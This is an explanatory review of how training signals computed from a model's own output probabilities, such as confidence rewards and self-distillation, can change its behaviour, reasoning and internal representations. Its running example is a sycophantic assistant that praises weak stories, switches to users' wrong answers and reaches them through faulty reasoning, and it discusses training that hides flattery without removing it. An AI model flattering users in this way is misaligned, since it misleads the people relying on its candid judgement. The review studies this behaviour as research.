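# Which model properties can be shaped using only the model's own output distributions

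## The output distribution and the properties in question

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Developers first train it to predict text, most of it written by people. They then usually train it further using judgements of its answers, such as ratings from people, comparisons with known solutions, or the results of running its code. These judgements cost money, and on hard enough tasks nobody can supply them reliably. Researchers have therefore built training methods that use the model's own probabilities instead. Some methods reward answers that the model gives with high confidence, and others train the model to answer as it would if a helpful instruction came before every question.

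A signal computed from a model's output probabilities applies directly to how the model answers. It is less obvious whether the signal can also change the model's written reasoning, its internal computation, skills it may not show, or its aims, if it has anything like aims.

### From a text to the probability of an answer

Models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, and its layers transform these lists in sequence, with each position drawing on the positions before it. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. The network then multiplies the final list at the last position by a stored list for each token in the vocabulary, which gives each token a raw score called a logit.

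The softmax function turns logits z into probabilities that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, a number that whoever runs the model can set. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy customer-service agent with only four possible next tokens:

| Next token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
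| escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

A program can take the most likely token every time (greedy decoding) or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). It appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again. Lower temperatures concentrate probability on the most likely token and higher ones spread it out, but the ranking of the four tokens is the same in every column. Many systems also use top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens before drawing one.

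A model's output distribution consists of the probabilities it assigns, given a text, to every possible next token and so to every possible answer. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the text and the tokens before it. For example, a three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5 has probability 0.27.

The product of token probabilities shrinks quickly with length, so researchers usually average log-probabilities over tokens instead. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two measures that are easy to confuse. Sequence surprisal is the average negative log-probability of the tokens the model actually produced. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens at a given step. Neither is the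 probability that the answer is true, and both can be low when the model is confident in a false answer.

### Comparing distributions and changing weights

KL divergence measures how far one distribution P is from another distribution Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ P(i) log(P(i)/Q(i))

The KL divergence between two distributions is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are equal. Suppose an assistant reads a user's weak short story and opens with praise with probability 0.9 and with criticism with probability 0.1. When the instruction "be candid" precedes the story, each probability is 0.5. The divergence from the candid distribution to the ordinary one is 0.51 in natural-log units, and the divergence in the other direction is 0.37.

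*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes training a student model to match a teacher's distribution. Forward KL, from teacher to student, gives weight to every output to which the teacher assigns high probability. Reverse KL penalises the student for assigning probability to outputs to which the teacher assigns little. When the student cannot match the teacher exactly, training with forward or reverse KL leads to different student distributions.

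The KL divergence between two models over a whole answer is the sum of their next-token divergences, averaged over texts drawn from the first model's distribution. It also limits how much their answers can differ. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) restates a standard inequality, which implies that if the divergence on a prompt is 0.02, no feature of the answer can differ in frequency by more than ten percentage points. This guarantee is strong, but it covers only the text produced for that prompt. The models could still differ greatly on other prompts or in their activations.

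Training changes the weights, the stored numbers that determine what the network computes. The developer picks a loss, a number that is lower when the output is better. For plain text prediction, the loss is the negative log-probability of the correct next token. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and a training step moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If the correct token in the table were "ask for clarification", then at T = 1 the step would push its logit up in proportion to 0.858 (one minus its probability) and push every other token's logit down in proportion to that token's probability. The calculation runs backwards through the layers, so a loss computed only from outputs still changes weights deep inside the network, which the network also uses for every other text.

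Reinforcement learning trains the model on a score instead of a correct token. The model samples several answers, a reward function scores them, and the training step raises the log-probability of answers that scored above average and lowers it for the rest. Training is on-policy when the model being trained generates the text, as it does here.

What happens if there is no score, and the model simply trains on whatever it samples? In expectation, nothing:

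E[∇ log π(y)] = Σ π(y) · ∇π(y)/π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0

In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on its own answers to 3,000 questions over five rounds. Accuracy on a separate test hardly changed, going from 57.3% to 56.7%, but the entropy of the model's answers fell by 60% between the first set and the last. The researchers traced the fall to training on each answer twice and to top-p sampling, which excluded the least likely tokens. When they removed both, entropy stayed flat, though they ran that version only once.

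Confidence can change a lot while accuracy stays the same. A method meant to teach a model something from its own samples has to add either a way of selecting or weighting those samples or some other text.

### What counts as an own-output signal

An own-output signal is a training signal computed only from the output distribution of the model being trained, possibly after giving the model extra text to read. The literature has several overlapping names for such signals. Papers often call confidence scores "intrinsic" or "internal" to the model, but they nearly always mean that the scores come from the logits and probabilities, not the activations.

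The purest signals use almost nothing but the model's probabilities or samples. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) divides them into certainty-based rewards, such as a reward for low token entropy, and ensemble-based rewards, such as a point for each answer that agrees with the majority of samples. Both are forms of self-reward, in which the model scores its own answers.

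Other signals depend on how the model responds to added text. In context distillation, the model learns to answer without a given context as it would answer with it. The training target is the output distribution of the copy that sees the context, called the self-teacher. In self-critique, the model assesses its own answer in writing, often against a written principle, and the assessment guides a revision or a choice between answers. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) uses a similar method called self-judging, in which the model being trained compares two of its own answers and picks the better one.

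Added text can also bring in outside information. Song and Zheng compare self-teachers that are given a reference solution, an expert demonstration, feedback on an attempt, or a system instruction. Each target is still formally the model's own output distribution, but a self-teacher given the reference solution passes on a correct answer that somebody else supplied, and any gain may come from that answer. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) lists the option of using a solution assembled by majority vote among the model's own samples, which brings in no outside answer.

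| Signal | What it uses besides the model's probabilities | Own-output signal? |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in an answer | Nothing | Yes |
| Agreement among samples | A rule for when two answers match | Yes |
| Self-teacher with an instruction | The instruction | Yes, with added text |
| Self-critique | A principle and a request for criticism | Yes, with added text |
| Self-teacher with a worked solution | A correct answer | No |
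| Unit tests or a proof checker | A program's verdict | No |
| Distillation from another model | That model's outputs | No |
| Training on activations | Direct access to the inside | No |

This report excludes activations, although they also belong to the model, because a training signal that uses them acts on the model's internals by construction. The open question is whether a signal that uses only outputs can do so too.

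People still choose the questions, write the principles, word the judging prompt and decide which samples to filter out. Even majority voting needs a rule for extracting a final answer, which is easy for a sum and hard for an essay. Yang and colleagues point out that many self-judging methods still start from a model trained on human examples and use judging formats that people designed. The term "self-improvement" is looser still. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines it to allow separate teachers, verifiers and reward models, as long as the loop runs without continuous human help.

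### A flattering assistant and four kinds of property

The assistant in the earlier example, which praises weak stories, shows a general tendency that researchers call sycophancy. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) treats it as a by-product of training on human preferences. If a developer trains the assistant on some own-output signal, hoping to make it candid, what counts as success depends on which property the developer has in mind.

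Outward behaviour is what the assistant does in its final answers. A lower rate of flattery on prompts that were not in the training data is evidence that this behaviour has changed. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, measure a version of this. They ask a question neutrally, ask it again with a hint such as "I think the answer might be B", and count how often the model gives the hinted answer. The hint always differs from the model's first answer and from the correct answer, if there is one. When Llama-3.1-8B had first answered correctly, it switched to the user's wrong suggestion 51% of the time. The models tested are from around 2024 and the figures are out of date, but the method works for any model.

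Written reasoning is the text a model produces before its final answer. When asked to reason first, Llama-3.1-8B switched less often, only 25% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 8% to 17%. Feng and colleagues also found reasoning that reached the user's answer through calculation errors or by leaving out one side of the argument, so a fall in flattering answers does not show that the reasoning improved. It would be better evidence if the reasoning weighed the story's faults in the same way whether or not the user sounded proud of it. Own-output signals can act directly on written reasoning because it is sampled output, but it may not reflect the computation that produced the answer.

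Internal representations are the patterns in a model's activations that carry information. Researchers look for them with probes, simple classifiers trained on activations. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, prompted Gemma-2 to agree with users out of warmth, for approval, or to avoid conflict. A classifier that saw only the replies identified the mode of agreement 57.8% of the time, while probes separated the modes perfectly from layer 14 onwards. The perfect separation may partly reflect the prompts, because each mode had its own persona prompt and the probes could pick up traces of it. Without personas, when only the described situation differed, probe accuracy was still 96.7% at layer 18. But removing the directions that distinguished the modes changed the model's output by less than 7%.

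A probe can therefore find information that the model barely uses. For the flattering assistant, a lower probe score after training would be weak evidence of internal change. Researchers could get stronger evidence from an intervention, such as adding a steering vector that produced flattery before training and checking whether it still does. A steering vector is a direction in the activations that shifts behaviour towards some trait.

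A latent capability is a skill that does not show in a model's ordinary outputs but returns after little further training, so it belongs with the internals. For example, the assistant that praises everything may still be able to find the flaws in a story. If it learns to find flaws accurately in new stories from a few dozen examples of honest criticism, and a comparable model without the skill needs thousands, then the assistant already had the skill. The same test can show whether candour training removed the flattery. If a handful of flattering examples fully restores the old behaviour, the training hid the flattery but left the mechanism for it in place.

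A latent goal is an aim that would explain a model's choices across situations, including ones it was never trained or tested on. The assistant might flatter because it seeks the user's approval, because it avoids conflict, or, with no aim at all, because praise tends to follow a shared story in its training data. All three accounts predict the same flattering review, but they predict different behavior in other situations, such as when the assistant runs a proud programmer's code, the tests fail, and it has to report the results. If training on story reviews alone also made those reports honest, that would be better evidence of a changed goal than another thousand candid reviews, though a broader habit of bluntness could produce the same result.

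## What an update computed from outputs can change

Suppose a developer wants to make the flattering assistant candid but can train it using only the assistant's own output probabilities. The simplest plan is to sample reviews from the assistant and train it to make them more likely. On average, this doesn't change the assistant, and every training signal computed from a model's own outputs is a way around that problem.

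### Why unfiltered samples teach nothing

If the model assigns probability p(y) to each answer y on a given prompt, the average training step is Σ p(y) ∇ log p(y), which is zero because the probabilities sum to one whatever the weights are.

The assistant opens with praise with probability 0.9 and with criticism with probability 0.1. Each praising sample raises the logit for praise by 0.1 (one minus the probability of praise), and each critical sample lowers it by 0.9. Praising samples are nine times as common but change the logit by a ninth as much, so the two effects cancel on average.

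*Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) derives the same result and calls the model a fixed point of such training. The result holds only on average. Each finite batch of samples moves the model slightly in a random direction, and the next batch comes from the changed model, so the model can drift. The result also requires fresh samples from exactly the distribution being trained, at temperature 1 and with no tokens cut off. The run in which Sumit and colleagues saw entropy fall did not meet these conditions.

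Rewards obey the same identity. If every answer earns the same reward, the average step is that reward times zero. Only differences between rewards matter, so subtracting the average reward r̄ changes nothing:

Σ p(y) r(y) ∇ log p(y) = Σ p(y) (r(y) − r̄) ∇ log p(y)

### What breaks the symmetry

To get a non-zero average step, the developer has to weight the samples unequally or train towards some distribution other than the model's current one. Training towards a target distribution q pushes the logit of each answer y in proportion to q(y) − p(y). Training on a reward pushes it in proportion to p(y)(r(y) − r̄). For the flattering assistant, these formulas give the following pushes on the logit for praise:

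| Training signal | Push on praise |
|---|---|
| Its own samples, unfiltered | 0 |
| Its own samples, drawn at temperature 0.5 | +0.09 |
| Reward equal to the answer's log-probability | +0.20 |
| Self-judging that awards 1 to criticism and 0 to praise | −0.09 |
| Self-teacher told to be candid (probabilities 0.5 and 0.5) | −0.40 |

Only the signs are comparable between rows, since doubling a reward doubles the size of its update. The signs show that signals computed from a model's own outputs can change its behaviour in opposite directions. Rewarding confidence makes this assistant more flattering, because it is confident in its flattery. Having the model judge its own outputs reduces flattery only if it judges candour to be better and sometimes samples a critical review. A self-teacher can raise the probability of criticism that the assistant would almost never produce unprompted, as long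 as the instruction elicits it.

Changing only the sampling worked surprisingly well on programming problems, though it looks like the least promising option. Zhang and colleagues had each model write one solution to each of about 10,000 contest problems, at an altered temperature and with unlikely tokens cut off. They removed empty responses and one-line stubs, checked nothing else, and trained each model on the rest of its solutions. The share of LiveCodeBench v6 problems that Qwen3-30B-Instruct solved rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. On hard problems, its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts rose from 31.1% to 54.1%. All six models they tried improved, though one gained only 2.1 points.

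The proposed explanation is that code contains two kinds of position. At a "lock", only one token is right, and any probability on other tokens risks a bug. At a "fork", several tokens begin reasonable solutions, and the model does better if it explores them, so no single temperature suits both. Cutting off unlikely tokens removes nearly all the alternatives at a lock but leaves several at a fork, and a high sampling temperature then evens out the probabilities of the remaining tokens. Training builds this pattern into the model. Adjusting the original model's temperature without training moved its score only between 41.3% and 43.5%.

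The correctness of the samples seems to matter little. In one test, the researchers raised the sampling temperature to 2 without truncating the distribution, and about 62% of the resulting "solutions" contained no code. Training on them still brought the model's score to 48.1%.

The target distribution keeps the surviving tokens in their original order, so a model that matched it exactly would have the same most likely next token in every context as before. The update changes how strongly the model favours that token in each context, so it is probably not teaching the model to program in the usual sense. The change can still make a large difference to a long program, where one mistake ruins the result. This is also consistent with Sumit and colleagues' finding that confidence can change while accuracy on questions stays flat.

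### How a loss on outputs reaches the inside

All of these signals act on outputs. The argument about what they can do to anything else has four steps.

1. The loss depends on the weights only through the output distribution on the training texts. Two settings of the weights that give the same probabilities on those texts have the same loss. (With a self-teacher, this treats the teacher's target as fixed during the step.)
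2. Training follows the gradient of the loss. By the chain rule, this gradient is ∇L = Jᵀ∇ℓ, where ∇ℓ describes how the loss changes with each output and J describes how each output changes with each weight.
3. A direction in weight space that leaves all those outputs unchanged, to first order, therefore gets no push.
4. An internal property, such as the strength of some pattern in the activations, is also a function of the weights. Call it φ. Under gradient descent it changes at the rate −∇φ·∇L, which is zero if the directions that change φ do not overlap with the directions that change the outputs.

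A loss on outputs can therefore change an internal property only if the property depends on weights that also affect those outputs. The property and the outputs need not be related in meaning. Answers to prompts outside the training set also change only because they depend on weights that the training prompts use.

Nearly every weight in a language model affects some output, so almost any training will slightly change almost any internal property. But the loss is the same for two models that produce the same outputs, even if their internals differ. If candour training makes the assistant less eager for approval internally, that is because gradient descent from its particular starting weights happened to produce that change.

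The premises also leave out some common training practices, such as weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, and optimisers that rescale the step for each weight separately. Either can change the weights in ways that do not affect the model's outputs. But neither carries any information about flattery or honesty, so they are a poor way to target such properties.

### Two weights and one product

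A network with only two weights makes the argument concrete. It multiplies its input by a and then by b, so its output depends only on the product ab. Let r be the amount by which the output on an input of 1 falls short of the target. With squared error and very small steps (the limit called gradient flow), the weights change at the rates

da/dt = r·b and db/dt = r·a

Both weights move whenever there is an error, but a² and b² change at the same rate, 2rab, so their difference, a² − b², stays constant. This holds for any sequence of targets and any loss that depends only on the output.

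Now compare a network at (2, 0.5) with one at (1, 1). Both have the product 1 and give the same output on every input. The product changes at the rate

d(ab)/dt = r(a² + b²)

The factor a² + b² is 4.25 for the network at (2, 0.5) and 2 for the one at (1, 1). The two networks start with identical outputs, but given the same error, their outputs begin to change at different speeds.

Suppose training continues until both products reach 2. The balanced network ends at about (1.41, 1.41). The other keeps its difference of 3.75 between a² and b² and ends at about (2.15, 0.93). The two networks' outputs match again, but training has increased the weight a by 41% in the balanced network and by only 7% in the other, where b has grown by 86%.

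The contrast is sharper when the output is zero. Networks at (3, 0) and (0.1, 0) both output zero, but the first starts to learn a positive product 900 times faster. This is a toy version of a latent capability, and relearning experiments test for the same effect in language models whose outputs have been matched.

Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, solve a slightly larger version exactly, with a list of weights w in place of b. If both layers learn at the same rate, the conserved quantity is a² minus the squared length of w. They also trained larger, nonlinear "student" networks to imitate a small "teacher" network. Students that started at the same overall scale but with a different balance between layers learned quite different internal features. In one two-dimensional example, the students' first-layer weights aligned closely with the teacher's when the later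 layer started with the larger weights, but did not align at all when the imbalance was reversed.

Language models have conserved quantities too. In *Transformative or Conservative?*, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) describe all of them for a single attention layer, the component that lets each position in a text use information from other positions. They also show that a residual block, which adds its result to its input, conserves the same quantities as the block without that addition.

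These results assume gradient flow, but real training takes finite steps. In the two-weight network, a step of size h multiplies a² − b² by 1 − h²r². With a step size of 0.01 and an error of 1, each step changes a² − b² by one part in 10,000, so the law holds approximately for a long time. Weight decay breaks it faster, because it shrinks a² − b² steadily towards zero even when the error is zero. The conserved quantities of a real model are therefore better thought of as slow to change than as fixed. They are also properties of the weights, and nobody has shown that any of them corresponds to something as interesting as a goal.

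### Equal distributions and the final layer

A language model's outputs reveal more about its last layer than the two-weight network might suggest.

Let f(x) be the list of final-layer activations after the network reads the text x, and let g(y) be the stored list for the token y. The logit of y is the product f(x)·g(y), computed by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, start from a known theorem about models of this form. The theorem requires the activations f(x) to vary across texts in every direction of the final layer, and the lists g(y) to do the same across tokens. This diversity condition can hold only if there are more tokens than the final layer has dimensions. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and a final layer of at most a few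 thousand numbers.

Suppose that two models have final layers of the same size, that they satisfy the condition, and that they assign exactly equal probabilities to every token after every text. Then there is a single invertible matrix A with

f(x) = A f′(x)

for every text x, where f′ belongs to the second model. The proof is short. Equal probabilities imply equal differences between logits, so for any token y and a fixed reference token y₀,

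f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀))

If we choose as many tokens as the final layer has dimensions, with linearly independent differences g(y) − g(y₀), we get a system of linear equations. Solving it for f(x) gives a fixed matrix times f′(x).

This result means that if a linear probe can read a concept from the final layer of one model, another linear probe can read it from the final layer of the other.

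Equivalent models can still differ in some ways. The two-weight network is the one-dimensional case, with a in the role of f and b in the role of g. Its settings (2, 0.5) and (1, 1) count as equivalent because multiplying by 2 turns one hidden value into the other, yet they respond differently to further training. *Position* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that different weights can define the same language model distribution but still affect how well the model fine-tunes.

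There is a second gap if the diversity condition fails. If the final layer has three numbers and no token's list uses the third, that number could carry information about the text without affecting any probability. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the theorem for such cases, which also covers models with final layers of different sizes. Equal distributions then fix only the part of the final layer that affects the logits, again up to an invertible linear map. Under suitable conditions, a given linear property holds either in all models with the same next-token distribution or in none.

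### When the match is only close

Training never makes two distributions exactly equal, and the guarantee does not extend to distributions that are only close in KL divergence, the measure developers usually use. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even though no linear map brings their final layers close together.

The construction is easiest to picture in two dimensions. Each token has an arrow of the same length pointing in a different direction, and each text lies nearest to the arrow of its most likely next token. Shuffling the arrows among the tokens, and moving each cluster of texts with its arrow, gives the second model. Each text is still nearest to the arrow of its most likely next token, but the clusters have different neighbours. Under a suitable shuffle, no linear map turns one arrangement into the other.

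Lengthening all the arrows equally makes both models more certain of the same top token, which leaves less probability on the other tokens, where they disagree. In the researchers' simulation, lengthening the arrows from 3 to 18 cut the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. A standard measure of linear similarity, which is 1 for perfectly related representations, stayed at or below 0.001.

The KL divergence misses the difference because it weights each token by its probability. Suppose one model gives some token a probability of one in 100 million, another gives it one in 10,000, and the two otherwise agree. The log-probabilities differ by 9.2, a large gap in logits, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0001.

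Similar shuffling also occurs without a deliberate construction. When an image classifier was trained twice from different random starts, the cluster for trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one run and between automobiles and horses in the other. The two runs had almost the same test loss, but they were not close in KL divergence, which was about 1.1, so this example illustrates the shuffling but not the full theorem.

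If the distance between two models' outputs gives enough weight to unlikely tokens, a small distance can guarantee that their final layers are similar. The 2025 paper defines such a distance by rescaling both models' log-probabilities to a common spread, subtracting them, and measuring how much the difference varies across texts and across tokens. The distance is essentially the worst case over these comparisons. If it is at most ε, a measure of dissimilarity between the final layers is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. Since that dissimilarity is always at most about 1, the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.000125 for a final layer with 4,000 dimensions. The paper's own image classifiers were not close enough for the bound to apply, even with M equal to 2.

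The follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, uses something simpler: the root-mean-square difference between the two models' logits, after centring them. A small logit distance does imply linearly similar final layers. The paper also shows how far the KL divergence can stand in for it. If neither model ever gives any token a probability below τ, then

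(logit distance)² ≤ (4 (log τ)²/τ) × KL

With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, which makes the factor in front about 23 million. Even a KL divergence of 0.0001, an excellent match in practice, then gives no useful guarantee.

The researchers tested whether this matters by training new networks to imitate a bird classifier (the teacher), whose final layer also encoded one of 33 attributes of each bird, such as the colour of its crest. The networks that imitated it by minimising KL divergence reached 93% accuracy on labels, against the teacher's 91%. But a linear probe recovered the attribute from their final layers only 6% of the time, compared with 92% for the teacher and 3% by chance. For networks that matched logits instead, the probe recovered it 75% or 72% of the time, depending on the exact loss, and accuracy on labels was almost the same.

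It is unclear how much of this carries over to a model trained on its own outputs, because the experiment used small image classifiers and the students did not start from the teacher's weights. A self-teacher and its student start as the same network, so their internals may stay similar simply because the weights have not moved far. The theorems also cover only the similarity that matching outputs guarantee, and networks are usually more similar than that. Nielsen and colleagues also found in 2025 that wider networks, trained separately on a simple task, learned more similar representations than narrow ones.

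Developers training a model on its own outputs have a practical advantage over someone copying a model through a commercial service, who may see only text or a few probabilities. They have all the self-teacher's logits and could train the student to match them directly, including those for unlikely tokens. However, the logits for unlikely tokens may be mostly noise, and the student would then learn the noise too.

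The theorem also assumes equal distributions on every possible text, but training covers only some of them. Reizinger and colleagues trained small transformers on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. They gave the models prompts that could not occur in the training data, such as "abaa", and checked whether the completions still contained equal numbers of a's and b's. An ordinary model's completions did so 43.7% of the time. Two other versions, which the researchers had pushed towards or away from the counting rule with extra training, reached the same minimal test loss but behaved very differently on these prompts. For the assistant, the equivalent is a situation that the candour training did not cover, such as the proud programmer's failing tests.

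### The layers in between

Everything so far about equal distributions concerns the final layer. The theorem treats f as a black box, so it implies nothing about how the network computes f(x).

Suppose a network has to decide whether the sum of two numbers is even. One network might add the numbers and check the result. Another might check whether each number is even and compare the two answers, without computing the sum. Both could pass identical activations to the final layer and so produce the same probabilities. A probe for the sum would find it in the middle of the first network but not the second. Nielsen and colleagues say that extending their analysis to earlier layers would need identifiability results for intermediate representations, which are still an open problem.

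The available results for simple networks are mostly negative. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyses two-layer linear networks and finds that they can compute the same function with different hidden representations, or different functions with similar ones.

They also find an exception that may matter more for real models. Networks whose outputs are robust to small random changes in the weights have much less freedom, and must use representations specific to the task. In the two-weight network, small independent noise in a and b disturbs the product with a variance proportional to a² + b². When the product is 1, a² + b² is smallest at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where it is 2, compared with 4.25 at (2, 0.5). Requiring robustness therefore selects the balanced solutions, although the output alone does not distinguish them from (2, 0.5).

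If ordinary training favours robust solutions, language models with matching outputs may have more similar middle layers than the theorems require. But that similarity would come from the training process rather than the output signal, and a developer could not rely on it without inspecting the models' internals.

### How much structure the outputs expose

Outputs do not determine the middle layers, but they contain far more structure than a list of separate answers would. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) study this structure by arranging a model's logits in a table. Each row is a prompt, and each column is a possible continuation paired with a possible next token. Each entry is the logit of that token after the prompt and continuation, centred so that the logits at each step average zero.

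The rank of such a table is the number of rows needed to build all the others as weighted sums. If every prompt led to unrelated behaviour, the rank would be about as large as the table allows. The researchers found that tables from a wide range of modern models are close to tables of much lower rank. This finding goes beyond the limit that the final layer's size puts on next-token logits, because it holds across whole continuations.

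They measured this with singular values, which give the size of each independent component of the table in decreasing order. In OLMo-7b, an open model, the i-th singular value falls roughly as i to the power −0.536. Because 0.536 is just above one half, the squares of the singular values have a finite sum however large the table grows, so a fixed number of components can reach any given accuracy. A smaller version of the model had an exponent of about 0.374 before training, so models learn this structure, and most of it appears early in training.

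"Low rank" still overstates how well relatively few components can approximate the table. If the power law with exponent 0.536 held exactly for an infinite table, about 9,000 components would capture half of its total squared size, but capturing nine-tenths would take tens of trillions. The approximation looks better when the researchers measure it by KL divergence, which, as before, gives little weight to errors on unlikely tokens.

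The relations between prompts are surprisingly stable. When the researchers replaced the continuations with random strings of tokens, weighted sums of prompts that had cancelled out before mostly still did. Many of the same relations also held in other models. To generate text from these relations, the researchers expressed a target prompt as a weighted sum of other prompts, ran the model only on those others, and combined the logits with the same weights to choose each next token. This produced coherent continuations of the target, which clearly reflected its subject even when the other prompts were nonsense. But finding the weights required first running the model on the target with various continuations attached.

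This suggests that when a model is trained on outputs, its answers to different prompts cannot change independently. If the logits for its review of a proud author's story are nearly a weighted sum of its logits on other texts, and this relation survives training, then training on those texts must also change the review. This dependence might help explain how traits can pass between models through unrelated text. However, the experiments examined models at fixed points in their training and did not test whether a given training step preserves these relations.

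In a second paper, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) prove that an algorithm can learn a close copy of a model's whole output distribution in polynomial time, using only the model's logits for texts the algorithm chooses. The proof requires the model's logit table to be close enough to low rank. Real models do not yet meet this condition. In OLMo2-1b, the approximation error falls much more slowly with rank than the proof requires. A simplified version of the algorithm, applied to a very small model trained on children's stories, produced readable but odd sentences.

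The copy keeps a single list of numbers as its state and multiplies the list by a matrix for each token it reads. Unlike a transformer, it has no attention and no stack of layers. So in the case the proof covers, an algorithm can recover nearly everything about a model's outputs and still produce a machine that works entirely differently.

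## Confidence and agreement as rewards

To reward a model for confidence or for agreement among its samples, a developer needs little more than a set of questions and the model's own answers, which is less than any other own-output signal requires.

### Scoring an answer

Suppose an answer y has n tokens, and pₜ is the model's next-token distribution at step t. He and colleagues compare five rewards:

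| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Probability | p₁(y₁) × p₂(y₂) × … × pₙ(yₙ) |
| Average log-probability | (1/n) Σ log pₜ(yₜ) |
| Negative entropy | −(1/n) Σ H(pₜ) |
| Self-certainty | (1/n) Σ KL(U‖pₜ) |
| Majority vote | 1 if y gives the most common final answer among N samples, otherwise 0 |

H is the entropy, and U is the distribution that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability.

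The four confidence scores can rank the same predictions differently. Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens. At one step, the model gives them probabilities of 0.49, 0.49, 0.01 and 0.01. At a second step, it gives one token 0.9 and splits the remainder equally among the other three. Entropy is 0.79 at the first step and 0.43 at the second, so the entropy reward is higher at the second, where one token is much more likely than the rest. Self-certainty is higher at the first step, at 1.27 against 1.19, because it weights all four tokens equally and rises when any of them becomes very unlikely.

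Majority voting groups texts by their final answer and picks the most common answer, without using token probabilities. Despite the name, that answer's share can be well under half.

### What a model can learn from itself

The data-processing inequality, a result in information theory, seems to rule out this kind of training. As Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) state it in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, if Z depends on X only through Y, then Z carries no more information about X than Y does. Let X be the correct answers to some problems, Y the model's weights before training, and Z its weights after training on its own samples. Then training cannot add information about the correct answers.

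Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept this but reply that the gain is computational. A model may contain knowledge that takes a lot of computation to extract, and training can reduce the amount needed. For example, the number 8,051 fully determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, but finding them still takes work. Zenil and colleagues also allow that limited computation can make existing information accessible, but they worry that when one model supplies both the answers and the judgement, a rising score may mean only that the model's outputs agree with each other more.

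Greedy decoding can miss a language model's most likely answer. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. Three equally likely continuations follow A, and only one follows B. Greedy decoding picks A and ends with an answer of probability 0.2, although the answer that starts with B has probability 0.4. Computing the probability of a given answer takes one pass through the network, but finding the most likely answer requires a search over whole sequences. Huang and colleagues show that this search is NP-hard in the worst case, so no algorithm can always complete it in time polynomial in the answer's length unless P = NP.

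### Sharpening and coverage

Huang and colleagues define sharpening as moving a model towards the answers with the highest self-reward:

π̂(x) ≈ argmax_y r(y | x)

Here r is any score computed from the original model. The theory uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so a perfectly sharpened model always gives the original model's most likely answer. A model counts as (ε, δ)-sharpened if it gives that answer with probability at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of prompts. In practice, a probability above one half is enough, because each token of the answer then also has probability above one half given the tokens before it, so greedy decoding will find the answer.

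One way to sharpen a model is to draw N answers to each prompt, keep the most likely one, and fine-tune on the kept answers. Another is reinforcement learning with log-probability as the reward and a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the original model. The distribution that maximizes this objective is proportional to the original probabilities raised to the power 1 + 1/β. With β = 1, this means squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1, so 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

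Sampling can only select an answer that turns up. The paper measures this with a coverage coefficient,

C = E[1/π(y\*(x) | x)]

where y\*(x) is the likeliest answer to prompt x, π is the original model, and the average runs over prompts. If every likeliest answer has probability 0.05, C is 20, and it takes 20 draws on average to see one. A few hard prompts can dominate the average: with probability 0.5 on half the prompts and 0.001 on the other half, C is 501.

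For some families of models, any method that only samples answers and computes their likelihoods needs on the order of C/ε² samples. Fine-tuning on the likeliest of N samples comes close to this limit. A variant that adapts the number of samples to each prompt avoids this limit and needs only about C/ε.

Deliberate exploration can remove the dependence on C when the model has a helpful structure. In the paper's example, an answer's logit is a weighted sum of d known features. A learner can work out the weights from a modest number of answers and infer which answer is best without having to sample it by chance. The number of answers needed depends on d, whereas C can grow exponentially with d. The low-rank structure that Golowich and colleagues found in real models bears only a faint resemblance to a model with d known features.

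Coverage is also hard to achieve for long texts. A 100-token answer in which each token has probability 0.9 has an overall probability of about 0.00003. Huang and colleagues therefore prove versions of their results for answers whose probability is close to the highest. Majority voting eases the problem differently, because many different texts can count towards the same final answer.

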